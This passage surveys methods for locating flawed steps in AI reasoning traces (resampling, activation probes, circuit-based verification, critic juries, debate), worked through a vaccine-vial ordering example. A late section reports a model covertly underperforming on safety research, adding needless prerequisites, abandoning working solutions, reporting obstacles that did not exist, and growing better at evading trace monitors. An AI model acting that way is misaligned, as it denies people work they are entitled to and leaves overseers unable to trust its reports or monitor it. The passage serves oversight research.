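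The result does not hold in mathematics, where 9.2% of handwritten sentences had no local effect, compared with 32.3% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. That makes hand edits easier to defend for traces like the vial trace than for traces about difficult decisions.

### Influence spread over many sentences

Some influences never show up strongly in any one sentence. To study them, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They found 40 questions where the hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more often. For each question, they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

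They then removed the hint from the question, pasted in the first sentence of the trace, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The share of runs ending in the hinted answer usually rose gradually along the trace. Without the hint, the model didn't immediately reject any single sentence as badly reasoned, but together the sentences led it to the wrong answer.

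Suppose the share climbs by 40 points over 80 sentences, so that each sentence contributes half a point on average. With 100 runs and a share near 50%, the standard error would be five points, too large to detect a contribution that small. Even with perfect measurement, a reviewer who saw the top five sentences might see only a small part of the effect. Part of the effect also lies in what the model leaves out, which an excerpt cannot show. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint, suggesting that it reconsidered less.

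Hiring decisions gave similar results. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decided whether to interview candidates whose CVs were identical except for names suggesting a different gender and ethnicity. The researchers generated 500 traces for each version, restarted each trace once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. Across the eight CVs, the most influential types of sentence shifted the chance of an interview by only a few percentage points. One CV's largest drop, 5.9 points, came after remarks that the candidate was bilingual. On average, differences in which types of sentence appeared accounted for 77.5% of the difference in interview chances between Black female and White male candidates. An auditor could find this pattern by comparing thousands of traces, but a comment about languages would look ordinary to a reviewer reading only one.

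### Cheaper ways to find the steps that matter

This resampling is too slow for live review, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge. Several groups have looked for faster methods, usually by asking which steps they can delete or alter without changing the answer.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, trained probes to predict which reasoning steps are important. They took correct mathematics traces from five models and removed steps one by one. They kept a deletion only if at least four of five immediate answers were still right and the remaining text still looked like something the model would write. The steps left at the end made up 18 to 31% of the part of the trace they examined. They labeled these steps important and the steps dropped in the first pass removable.

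Their probes told the two groups apart with at least 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a strong Google model that read only the text, reached at most 60%. A probe uses only the activations from a step and the text before it, so it could score steps while the model is still writing. Probes also worked about as well on activations from a different model reading the same trace. Someone who has the trace but not the original model's weights might therefore get the activations from an open model instead.

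The comparison somewhat favors the probes, which learned from thousands of labelled steps, while Gemini had only written instructions. The researchers also left out steps of medium importance, which are presumably the hardest to classify. Gemini's poor result still looks real, because deleting steps in the order it chose gave worse results than deleting them in random order for every model and dataset. A more serious limitation for reviewers is that every trace ended in a correct answer, so a probe for removability learns which steps support a right answer and has no training on steps that produced a wrong one.

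*Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (Chowdhury and Manocha, 2026) defines a minimal core as the smallest set of steps that preserves the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is right. The paper's program approximates this core by repeatedly deleting the step that seems to matter least, and it is supposed to keep a deletion only if the answer stays the same. On six sets of questions, it removed 46% of steps on average. The answer stayed the same in 86% of cases, although one would expect close to 100% under that rule.

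They also deleted steps one at a time and measured how much less likely the original answer became. The top three steps accounted for 65% of the total effect, but the traces had only about ten steps, so three were already about 30% of the text. The measure also understates the influence of repeated content. If the same wrong assumption appears twice in a trace, deleting either copy changes little, so both get low scores.

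The vial trace might have no core. The model reaches 252 in nine of ten runs from the question alone. If it also gives 252 when it has to answer immediately, all seven steps can be removed, including the wrong one.

### Steps that only look useful

A step can appear to do important work while the model makes no use of it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call such steps decorative. They slightly change the numbers in a step, make the model answer at once, and measure how far the probability of its original answer moves. They do this with the preceding text intact, which tests whether the step is necessary. They repeat it with the numbers in the preceding text changed too, which tests whether the step can support the answer by itself. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

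TTS = ½ (|effect with intact context| + |effect with altered context|)

Steps that score 0.005 or less count as decorative. On a set of mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps from Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, and nearly 60% of those from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. Decorative steps were mixed in with influential ones, so a reviewer could not avoid them by skipping one part of the trace. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy.

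Some of the decorative steps were self-checks. After the researchers altered the earlier numbers, a model could still give the answer that followed from the altered numbers, even with a correct check in its context. In the vial trace, changing the figures in step 6 would probably leave the answer at 252, and labeling the step to show this would warn the pharmacist not to rely on "Check".

The score ignores direction, so a step that corrects the answer can score the same as one that makes it wrong. It also relies on edited text and forced answers. If the model corrects an altered number without mentioning it, the step will look less influential than it was.

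### Do stated steps carry the answer?

Activation patching also measures a step's influence on the answer, but does so inside the network. The experimenter copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) applied it to puzzles made of invented words. The model gets a list of facts of the form "The r of X is Y" and has to follow a chain of two to six of them, stating the result of each step.

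For each step, the researchers changed one fact in the puzzle so that the step would give a different word, then ran the model on the changed puzzle. They copied the activations from the place where the model stated the new word into the same place in the original run. If the model was using its stated step, the final answer should switch to a specific word that the researchers could predict. Counting only that switch is stricter than counting any change, because damage to the network can also change the answer.

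In Qwen3-4B, a small model, the answer switched as predicted for 76.9% of steps, compared with 11.3% when a random position was patched. Most of the stated steps therefore influenced the answer. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68% on two-step puzzles to 30% on six-step ones.

Editing the word in the text gave a higher figure for Qwen3-4B, 88.2%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its stated steps, by 11.4 points on the same items. Part of that gap may come from patching itself, because only 83% of answers switched even when they patched the original fact in the question, which should have close to the maximum possible effect.

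Their conclusion seems to contradict the finding that handwritten edits understate influence, but the tasks are very different. In a lookup puzzle, the next step has to start from whatever word the previous step contains, so an edit is much harder for the model to ignore than an inserted doubt about blackmail. Neither study gives a correction factor that a reviewer could apply to other traces.

### What each method costs

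The table estimates the work for a trace of 500 steps. Short answers are forced ones, which cost much less than full runs.

| Method | Work for 500 steps | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual importance, 100 runs per step | 50,000 full runs | Restarting from a partial trace |
| Minimal core, deleting the least harmful step each time | Up to about 125,000 short answers | Prompting with an edited trace |
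| True-Thinking Score | About 2,000 short answers | Answer probabilities |
| Attention suppression | About 500 passes over the trace | Model weights |
| Receiver heads | One pass | Model weights |
| Removability probe | One pass, after training | Weights of this or a similar model |

The stricter measure in *Thought Branches* takes more compute than the method in the first row because each sentence may need several rounds of restarts. Only the methods in the last two rows look practical for live review, and neither has been tested on flawed steps.

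### Influence and error

Another problem from *Thought Anchors* shows how poorly a step's influence can indicate whether it contains an error. The task is to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The model counted 48 page numbers ending in 4 instead of 49, so its answer of 89 was one too low.

Bogdan and colleagues measured how much each sentence in this trace changed the chance of each later sentence appearing. The sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the chance of five later checking sentences by 25 to 32 percentage points each. One of those sentences rechecked the 4s in the hundreds place, which the model had already counted correctly. The trace still ended with the wrong answer. A reviewer who traced these influences would see a sensible doubt followed by a series of checks, and could easily become more confident in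 that answer.

A step's influence score does not indicate whether the step is correct, so the pharmacist should not rely on an influence ranking alone.

The engineer who wants to know why the model arrived at 252 does need a measure of influence. So does an auditor studying what drives a model towards blackmail or a biased hiring decision, who can run thousands of restarts before release. Measuring influence can also help find assumptions that people may want to overrule, such as the one about stock in step 4.

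Measuring a step's influence is also useful after someone has found an error by other means. She can restart the model 100 times from just before the flawed step and 100 times from just after it, which takes 200 runs instead of 50,000. If the model usually repeats the error, she should write the corrected step herself and have the model continue from there. With "divide by 0.95" in place of step 2, the runs on the vial problem should end at 253, which would confirm that the mistake left the clinic one vial short.

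## Using the model's internal signals to find flawed steps

An influence score can't distinguish a good idea from a mistake if both change the answer. To look for mistakes directly, researchers collect steps that someone has marked right or wrong, then train a classifier to predict those labels from the model's internal activity. This works only if the activity differs between right and wrong steps. It may well differ when the model makes a calculation error, but perhaps not when the model correctly carries out the wrong method, as in step 2 of the vial trace.

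### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2026) presents Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), a four-stage method for studying a model's mistakes much as a programmer studies the log of a failed program.

The researchers first replace the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with parts that people can interpret. An MLP is the block in each Transformer layer that transforms the activations for each token separately, and those activations mean little to a person. For each MLP, the researchers train a transcoder, which takes the same input and approximates the same output. The transcoder has 131,072 internal features, but only 128 can be active at once, which makes each feature more likely to represent something a person can name, such as multiplication.

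Second, they build an attribution graph for each step. A program starts from the modified model's predictions at the end of the step and works backwards to find what contributed most to them. The nodes of the graph are input tokens, active features and predictions, and each connection has a weight that measures how strongly one node influences another.

Third, they prune the graph to the parts that account for about 80% of the influence and describe it with measurements such as the number of active features, how active they are and in which layers, the entropy of the prediction, and how densely the nodes connect. Another is the length of the shortest path from any input token to a prediction, since a very long path might mean that the model is ignoring the question.

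Finally, a classifier made of many small decision trees uses the measurements to predict whether the step is wrong.

The researchers needed labelled steps to train it, so they had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, solve true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic expressions, and school word problems from the standard GSM8K dataset. A larger Llama model judged each step. For the logic and arithmetic problems, a program also checked whether the expression still had the right value after each step, and the researchers kept only steps on which the two checks agreed. Only the judge checked the word problems. On about 700 logic and arithmetic steps, the judge agreed with people 84.1% of the time, and people agreed with each other 87.3% of the time. Most disagreements were about steps after the first mistake in a solution, so the researchers discarded all such steps.

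### How well CRV ranks wrong steps

Zhao and colleagues compare CRV with black-box methods, which use only the model's output scores, and grey-box methods, which use raw activations. The table shows the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| | Logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Best black-box method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
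| Best grey-box method | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| CRV | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

CRV is clearly ahead on all three, but its lead would help a reviewer less than the scores suggest. If CRV ranks steps as well within one trace as across the whole dataset, then in a trace with one wrong step and 200 right ones, about 15 right steps would rank above the wrong one on average at its arithmetic score, and about 60 at its word-problem score.

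CRV can catch nearly every error only by raising many false alarms. When it is set to flag 95% of wrong steps, it also flags 37% of right steps in arithmetic and 80% in word problems. If 12 out of 1,000 arithmetic steps were wrong, it would flag about 11 wrong steps and 366 right ones, so only 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong.

CRV may be better at identifying correct steps than wrong ones. When Zhao and colleagues plotted its measurements in two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the region of correct steps, but some correct steps lay in an area with no wrong ones. A reviewer could use such a score to decide which steps to skip.

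On word problems, CRV does equally well with a graph taken at the end of the previous step, before the model has written the step being checked. In arithmetic, using the earlier graph lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.86. On word problems, CRV may therefore be partly detecting that the next step is difficult, whether or not the model gets it wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also chose a model that was not trained in long reasoning, because searching and backtracking would make individual computations harder to see. The study therefore left out the traces that reviewers find most difficult.

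### Errors differ from task to task

A classifier trained on one kind of problem mostly fails on another. After training on arithmetic, CRV had an AUROC of 0.57 on word problems, compared with 0.63 for a black-box method that needs no training. After training on logic, it scored 0.44 on word problems, worse than guessing. Wrong steps in different tasks seem to look different inside the network.

Training on all three sets together mostly solved this problem. The combined classifier scored 0.91 on arithmetic and 0.71 on word problems, about the same as the classifiers trained on each set alone, but it fell to 0.65 on logic. A clinic that wanted to check medicine orders this way would need marked mistakes from medicine orders or something very similar.

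### Repairing an error

Zhao and colleagues also used CRV to correct a mistake. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7, and got 105 instead of 147. CRV flagged the multiplication. Using the measurements that mattered most to the classifier, the researchers found a very active feature in the last layer, which they had linked to multiplication. They returned to the point just before the error, set that feature to zero, and let the model continue. This time it added 14 and 7 to get 21, and reached 147. They corrected a second error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak.

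These repairs are good evidence that the two features contributed to the two mistakes. They are weaker evidence that the patterns CRV relies on cause errors in general, because turning off a multiplication feature should make a model less likely to multiply whether or not those patterns cause errors. Zhao and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

### Correctness probes

A correctness probe needs neither transcoders nor graphs. For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of activations called a hidden state. A researcher averages the hidden states over all tokens in a step to get one list, h, and then fits a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, in the formula

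P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

so that the result is high for steps marked wrong and low for steps marked right. Here w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the products. That is very little work for a computer.

Zhao and colleagues tested probes like this one among their grey-box methods, and the probes did badly, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.56. A version with a small neural network in place of the formula did no better. For logic and word problems, the best layer to probe was layer 0, which contains only the token embeddings, before the network has computed anything from them. The most useful signal for these probes was apparently which words and numbers the step contained.

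Those scores are a poor basis for judging probing, because the probes were baselines in a paper about a competing method and two of the datasets contained very few errors. The probes for removable steps did far better on mathematics traces. Zhao and colleagues also cite two papers from 2025 that are more optimistic. *Knowing Before Saying*, by Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, argues that before a model finishes reasoning, its hidden states contain information about whether the reasoning will succeed. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, probes hidden states so that a model can verify its own work.

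Predicting whether a solution will succeed is easier to set up than finding a wrong step, because a program can label each solution by comparing its final answer with an answer key. But if those are the only labels, every step of a failed solution counts as a failure, including the sound steps before the mistake. A probe trained this way learns to recognise solutions that are going badly, which helps a team choose which traces to read. Finding the flawed step within a trace requires training the probe on labels for individual steps.

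The mix of right and wrong steps in a probe's training data affects its calibration. Suppose a developer trains a probe on equal numbers of each, and it gives a new step an 80% chance of being wrong, or odds of 4 to 1. Since the training data started from even odds, the evidence from the activations multiplied the odds by 4. If only one step in 100 is wrong in real traces, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same evidence raises them only to 4 to 99, or about 4%. A reviewer who sees "80% likely to be wrong" beside steps that are usually right will soon learn to ignore the tool. The developer can correct the probabilities with the same arithmetic, provided that right and wrong steps in the new traces otherwise resemble those in the training data. The developer can check this by labelling a sample of steps from actual use.

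### Would a probe flag step 2?

If the clinic runs a good correctness probe on the vial trace, the probe may or may not flag "Add 5% for waste: 2,520 doses", depending on what the model was computing when it wrote that line.

The model may be able to use both methods and have used the wrong one. Some of its activity might then still reflect dividing by 0.95, and a probe could detect the conflict even if the next-token probabilities showed little uncertainty. The error that CRV caught in the multiplication example seems to be of this kind. Like 2,400 × 1.05 = 2,520, the calculation 7 × 14 = 98 is correct, but it was the wrong one to do at that point. That model could also do the step correctly, and did so once the researchers turned off a single feature.

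On the other hand, the model may have learned to allow for 5% waste by adding 5%. There would then be no conflict to detect, because the model would write step 2 the same way it would write "Add 5% for sales tax", where adding 5% is right. CRV looks for errors in how the model carries out a computation, and here the model would carry it out as learned. The invented figures fit this explanation better, since the model adds 5% in about 93% of its runs, but it could still know the right method and rarely use it.

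A probe could learn to flag step 2 anyway if its training data contained many examples of this mistake. It would then detect a known error by its content, much as a written checklist would, whether or not the model internally represented the step as wrong. This could work well for a clinic that places similar orders every week, but it would not help with a kind of mistake that nobody has labelled yet.

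To get some idea of which explanation is right, the clinic could ask the model separately: "If I buy 2,520 doses and lose 5%, how many are left?" If the model answers 2,394, it has the knowledge needed to notice the mistake, though it may not have used that knowledge when it wrote step 2. If it answers 2,400, its activations probably contain no sign of the mistake for a probe to detect. In that case, the clinic could have a stronger open model read the trace and probe that model's activations instead. The removability probes worked about as well on another model's activations, but we can only guess whether correctness probes would too.

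### Nine tasks where reading the trace is not enough

Probes and classifiers should be compared with the obvious alternative of having a capable model read the trace. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built a testbed of nine tasks for this comparison in 2026. Most of the tasks involve predicting what a model will do next, detecting the effect of an intervention, or identifying how typical a response is, so they concern behaviour more than locating mistakes.

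The researchers tested three kinds of probe and a word-frequency classifier, TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are common in one text and rare in others. They also had several versions of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, read the text, some with labelled examples and some without. They scored the seven main tasks as the OwlSight researchers did, multiplying the success rates on real and clean cases, so random guessing scores 0.25. The most informative results come from data unlike the training data.

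On six of the nine tasks, the best probe or word-frequency classifier beat the best GPT-5.2 reader. Each of these simpler methods also averaged higher than every version of GPT-5.2 on unfamiliar data. But no method was best on every task, and Ivanova and colleagues caution that seven tasks are a small sample. On a task about spotting atypical answers, most methods scored close to chance.

The gap was widest when the methods had to predict whether Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. This is hard to predict because the model often states an answer and then starts checking it again. In one trace it checked the same correct answer 13 times. To get reliable labels, the researchers restarted the model 50 times from each point and kept only points where at least 45 runs had the same outcome. They also balanced the lengths of the excerpts, since a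 method could otherwise do well just by detecting that a trace was already long.

Probes trained on other subjects had an AUROC above 0.90 on these mathematics traces. GPT-5.2 predicted that the model would stop in at least 93% of the unfamiliar cases, but it stopped in only 50%. One version predicted a stop every time, so it identified every case in which the model stopped and none in which it didn't, and scored 0. Ivanova and colleagues tested only GPT-5.2 as the reader, with a few prompts, and they acknowledge that another combination of reader and prompt might do better.

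The word-frequency classifier had only the text, yet it did far better than GPT-5.2 on this task, so the words must have contained useful clues that the larger model did not use. Researchers can therefore conclude that activations contain information the text lacks only if a probe beats the best text-based method, which may be a very simple one. The result helps outside reviewers, who can count words without access to a model's weights.

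### Reasoning that never reaches the page

The flaws discussed so far all appear in the trace, but a model may also leave a flawed step out, and then no method of ranking steps can show it to a reviewer. For example, a misleading hint swayed one model's answers, but the model never mentioned the hint.

*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of how Astra, its flagship model from September 2026, underperformed on safety research. The model added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In a coding test, it completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task was described as safety research, compared with 16% when a matching task was described as capabilities research. In most of the sessions where staff first noticed the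 problem, the trace contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, points out that there is no evidence of a strategy. He thinks the model may judge these tasks sketchy but avoid refusing them openly. The traces did contain some hints, usually a brief ethical doubt. For this kind of misconduct, a rule that flags even mild doubts about the task might give a reviewer the best lead in the text.

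Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability is the share of traces in which a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning. In early 2026, OpenAI measured it in 13 reasoning models, and none exceeded 15.4%. These low scores were reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra reached 60.9% on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 16.1%. At the highest reasoning settings, some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning text, only commands to its tools.

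OpenAI says that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. However, the trend has continued with the newer Astra, which OpenAI found is better at evading trace monitoring in some tests (quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI traced the problem to several stages of development. Models that predict text better after initial training (those with lower perplexity) can do more without writing their reasoning down. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling its trace. Initial training aims only at better prediction, so developers can hardly avoid that part of the problem without building weaker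 models.

Internal signals can help here because the network computes activations for every token, including the tokens in a tool command. According to Financial Express, OpenAI is looking into monitoring these signals as an alternative to relying on visible reasoning alone. A probe for deliberate underperformance could, in principle, flag where a model abandons a working solution, even if the trace doesn't explain why. The reviewer would then see an action and the lines around it instead of a reasoning step.

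Training such a probe requires labelled examples of concealed misconduct, which are hard to collect. A developer can produce examples by telling a model to misbehave and hide it, but the activations may differ when a model does this unprompted. CRV's poor transfer between arithmetic and word problems is a reason to expect that a probe trained on prompted examples would work less well on unprompted misconduct.

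Developers can also try to get models to write more of their reasoning down. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the trace C. The training uses no monitor, so it does not teach the model to get past one. The researchers tried it on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, for example because earlier training had compressed them, and monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged traces, it helped both monitors and probes predict unsafe responses.

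This could bring an unstated reason into the text, where a selection rule can find it. It would not help with step 2, because a reader can already infer much about the answer from that step, and the problem is that the step and the answer are both wrong.

### From a score to something a reviewer can check

CRV takes too much time and computing power for routine review, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. It requires training a transcoder for every layer, which took 32 high-end processors and 10 billion tokens of training data for a small model, and then computing a graph for every step. A probe instead uses activations that the network already produces. Both methods need the model's weights, so the developer of a closed model would have to run them and share the scores.

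A score alone would not help the pharmacist much. If the screen shows "Step 2: 0.83", she may redo the multiplication, find it correct, and dismiss the warning. She needs to see the clinic's request next to the step, and ideally a question she can answer, such as "Will 2,520 doses still leave 2,400 after the loss?"

CRV can sometimes lead to a question like that. In the multiplication example, the active feature suggested that the model had multiplied too early, which anyone can check against the expression in a few seconds. But researchers had to trace the flag back to the feature and work out what it meant, which a reviewer with five minutes per trace cannot do. With a probe, a review tool could instead show the labelled training steps whose activations most resemble those of step 2. If most of them were wrong steps that added a percentage to cover a loss, the pharmacist would know what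 to check.

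## Letting models pick the steps to show

Unlike a probe, which gives only a score, a model that reads the trace can pick a step and explain what looks wrong with it, so the pharmacist has something to check. A separate critic, two models debating the trace, or the reasoning model itself can pick the step.

### Models that score each step

A step-scoring model, also called a process reward model, is a language model trained on steps that someone has labelled right or wrong. OpenAI collected the PRM800K dataset to train one. The model reads the problem and the trace up to a given step, then outputs a number such as the probability that the step is correct. A selection rule can then show the reviewer the lowest-scoring steps. This method needs only the text of the trace, whereas a correctness probe needs activations.

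The evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematics and code, according to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). In those fields, people can often verify a step by itself, but open-ended work by AI agents often has no step labels for the models to learn from.

Even in mathematics, step-scoring models can do badly. Hard2Verify is a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems in which people have labelled every step. Its developers tested 29 critics and step-scoring models, and the best of the step-scoring models got between 35 and 60 out of 100, as Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning Jury*. The measure is balanced F1:

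balanced F1 = 2RS / (R + S)

R is the share of wrong steps that the model flags, and S is the share of right steps that it leaves alone. Flagging half of the steps at random would score 50.

### A jury of critics

A critic gives its objections in words. The idea predates long reasoning traces. Saunders and colleagues studied self-critique in 2022, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists it among the methods for supervising models when human judgement is scarce or too weak. Since 2022, the usual approach has been to ask one strong model for a verdict. Wang and colleagues at Amazon argue that this is adequate for short outputs but fails on long traces, so they use several judges instead.

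Their program numbers the steps, and each model on the jury reads the problem, the trace and the final answer without seeing the others' reviews. Each juror lists defects, giving the step numbers, a description, supporting quotes from the trace, and a severity from neutral to fatal for each one. The prompt tells jurors to drop any comment that would fit a different problem equally well. For the vials, a good entry would be "Step 2 adds 5% to 2,400, but the clinic loses 5% of what it buys, so 2,520 doses leave only 2,394."

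The program can combine the lists in two ways. In consolidation, one model rereads the trace along with all the findings and decides which to keep. In deliberation, the jurors take turns arguing under a moderator model. The moderator sees only their discussion, not the trace, so that it cannot form its own opinion and steer the jury towards it.

The table gives results on Hard2Verify. The false alarms in the third column follow from the other scores that Wang and colleagues publish.

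| Critic | Wrong steps flagged | Right steps flagged | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 83% | 15% | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 63% | 10% | 73.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b alone, best of three runs | 55% | 7% | 69.3 |
| Three runs of gpt-oss-120b, deliberating | 79% | 14% | 82.3 |
| Five small and medium open models, deliberating | 77% | 15% | 80.8 |
| Five large models including GPT-5.4, deliberating | 87% | 18% | 84.4 |

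A jury helps mostly by catching errors that a single reader misses. When one critic is very good, as GPT-5.4 is here, the others add almost nothing. The main reasons to use a jury are therefore price and access. Three runs of gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, cost $12.35 for all 200 solutions, while one pass by Opus cost $79.13 and found fewer errors.

Majority voting works poorly because jurors seldom cite exactly the same step. It kept only 38 to 63% of the wrong steps, although 86 to 93% of the steps it kept were wrong. Pooling every juror's flags did nearly as well as deliberation, and better in two of six juries. A review tool could pool the flags and start with the steps that most jurors cited.

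These figures make critics look better than they would on long traces with few errors. A Hard2Verify solution has about nine steps, of which about four are wrong. In a trace with one wrong step and 200 right ones, a critic that flags 14% of right steps would raise 28 false alarms. The jurors are also instructed to flag every step that builds on an earlier error, so in the vial trace steps 3 and 7 could use up the pharmacist's budget of two steps, and she would want to see the earliest flagged step first.

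On DeltaBench, which has long traces from science, coding and general reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 61.8, the three-run jury 61.5 and Opus 58.4. GPT-5.4 and the jury each scored about 20 points lower than on Hard2Verify.

Critics can flag only a few steps even in long traces, though. Wang and colleagues ran a jury of four open models on 1,920 traces that another model, Nemotron 3 Super, wrote for competition problems. The traces averaged 154 steps, and the jury flagged between four and five per trace. At average length, those steps come to roughly 300 words, well within a budget of 1,200. Nobody labelled the steps in these traces, so it is unclear how many of the flags were right. The jury flagged at least one step in 372 of the 384 traces with a wrong answer, but also in 505 of the 1,536 with a correct one. A team that read only the flagged traces would skip more than half of the traces and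 miss 3% of the wrong answers.

### Step numbers or explanations

A critic's explanation takes time to read and could be wrong, so a tool might show the steps without it. Wang and colleagues tested what the explanation adds, using a model in place of the reviewer. For each of the 877 flagged traces, they had Nemotron solve the problem again. In one condition, it received the original trace and the numbers of the flagged steps. In the other, it also received the jury's description of each defect and its severity.

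| | Step numbers only | With explanation and severity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after retry | 71.2% | 76.2% |
| Wrong answers repaired (of 372) | 146 | 181 |
| Correct answers spoiled (of 505) | 27 | 18 |

Before the retry, 57.6% of these answers were correct. Some of the rise to 71.2% probably comes from having a second attempt, since the experiment compared only these two conditions. The difference between the conditions is better evidence, averaging 4.1 percentage points per problem (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6.1).

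It is uncertain whether people would gain as much. The pharmacist probably needs an explanation more than Nemotron does, since "step 2" alone would help her no more than a bare probe score. But she may accept a fluent explanation of a defect that does not exist, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the jury's descriptions were accurate.

### When critics make the same mistake

A critic can test the vial answer without following the model's working. It takes the order and simulates what happens to it:

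252 × 10 × 0.95 = 2,394 usable doses

The clinic needs 2,400 doses, so the answer is wrong. To find the faulty step, the critic applies the same test to the intermediate figures. Two doses for each of 1,200 patients is 2,400, so step 1 is correct. Buying 2,520 doses and losing 5% leaves 2,394, so step 2 is wrong. This kind of check doesn't depend on the model's confidence or the step's influence on the answer, so it can catch an error that the earlier rules miss.

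However, someone has to think of the check. A critic trained on similar text may have learned the same shortcut of adding 5% to allow for 5% waste. It would then calculate 2,400 × 1.05 = 2,520 and approve the step. Three such critics would all approve it, and the pharmacist might take their agreement as strong evidence.

The jury results give some idea of how often critics miss the same wrong steps. Each of the five small and medium open models caught between 35 and 50% of the wrong steps by itself. If their misses were independent, all five would miss the same step about 7% of the time, but they all missed 21.5% of the wrong steps. For the three runs of gpt-oss-120b, the figure was 26%, compared with 10% if the misses were independent. Using different models therefore did not remove the overlap. Part of it must come from errors that are hard for any reader, but the effect on a reviewer is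 the same.

A developer can reduce the harm from the overlap by giving critics different tasks. One critic can read the steps in sequence, while another sees only the request and the final answer and tests whether the answer meets the clinic's needs. Simulating the order applies the loss to the doses bought, which makes the shortcut harder to repeat. Ordinary software can then do the multiplication.

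### Two players and six pixels

A critic can also mislead by what it leaves out. One remedy is to give it an opponent, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

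"AI safety via debate" describes an experiment using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels. Two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One tried to get the judge to name the right digit, and the other a wrong one. According to OpenAI's account of the game, each player had to declare its digit in advance.

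The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the two players chose the six. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The judge improved even though one player was trying to fool it and chose half the pixels.

Suppose the digit is a 6 and a dishonest player claims it is a 5. With no opponent, that player could reveal only pixels that the two digits share, leaving out the stroke that closes the lower loop of the 6. The judge would be misled even though every pixel was genuine. An opponent can reveal a pixel from that stroke, where a 5 has no ink. The dishonest player therefore has to pick evidence that still looks convincing after the opponent reveals the most damaging counterevidence.

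Irving and colleagues stress that this works only if the players cannot fake what they reveal. In a review tool, software can confirm that a quoted step appears in the trace. This proves only that the model wrote the step, which may still be false. The clinic's request is stronger evidence than the trace, so the players should be able to quote it too.

Suppose one model must defend the answer 252 and another must attack it. The defender quotes step 6, the successful check. The attacker quotes step 2 alongside the line about losing 5% of doses, and calculates that 2,394 of the 2,520 doses would remain. The defender has no good reply. If the defender alone had chosen the steps, the pharmacist would have seen only the successful check. But if the attacker also treats adding 5% as correct, it won't point out the error, and the debate is no better than a single critic.

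Opponents could also search a very long calculation for an error. Irving and colleagues describe a procedure in which one player states the result at the end and at the halfway point, and the other names the half that contains a false claim. They repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks only that step. A trace of 500 steps would take nine rounds. The procedure only works if the state after each step can be written down exactly, which is true of the vials but not of most arguments.

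### Debates with human judges and quoted passages

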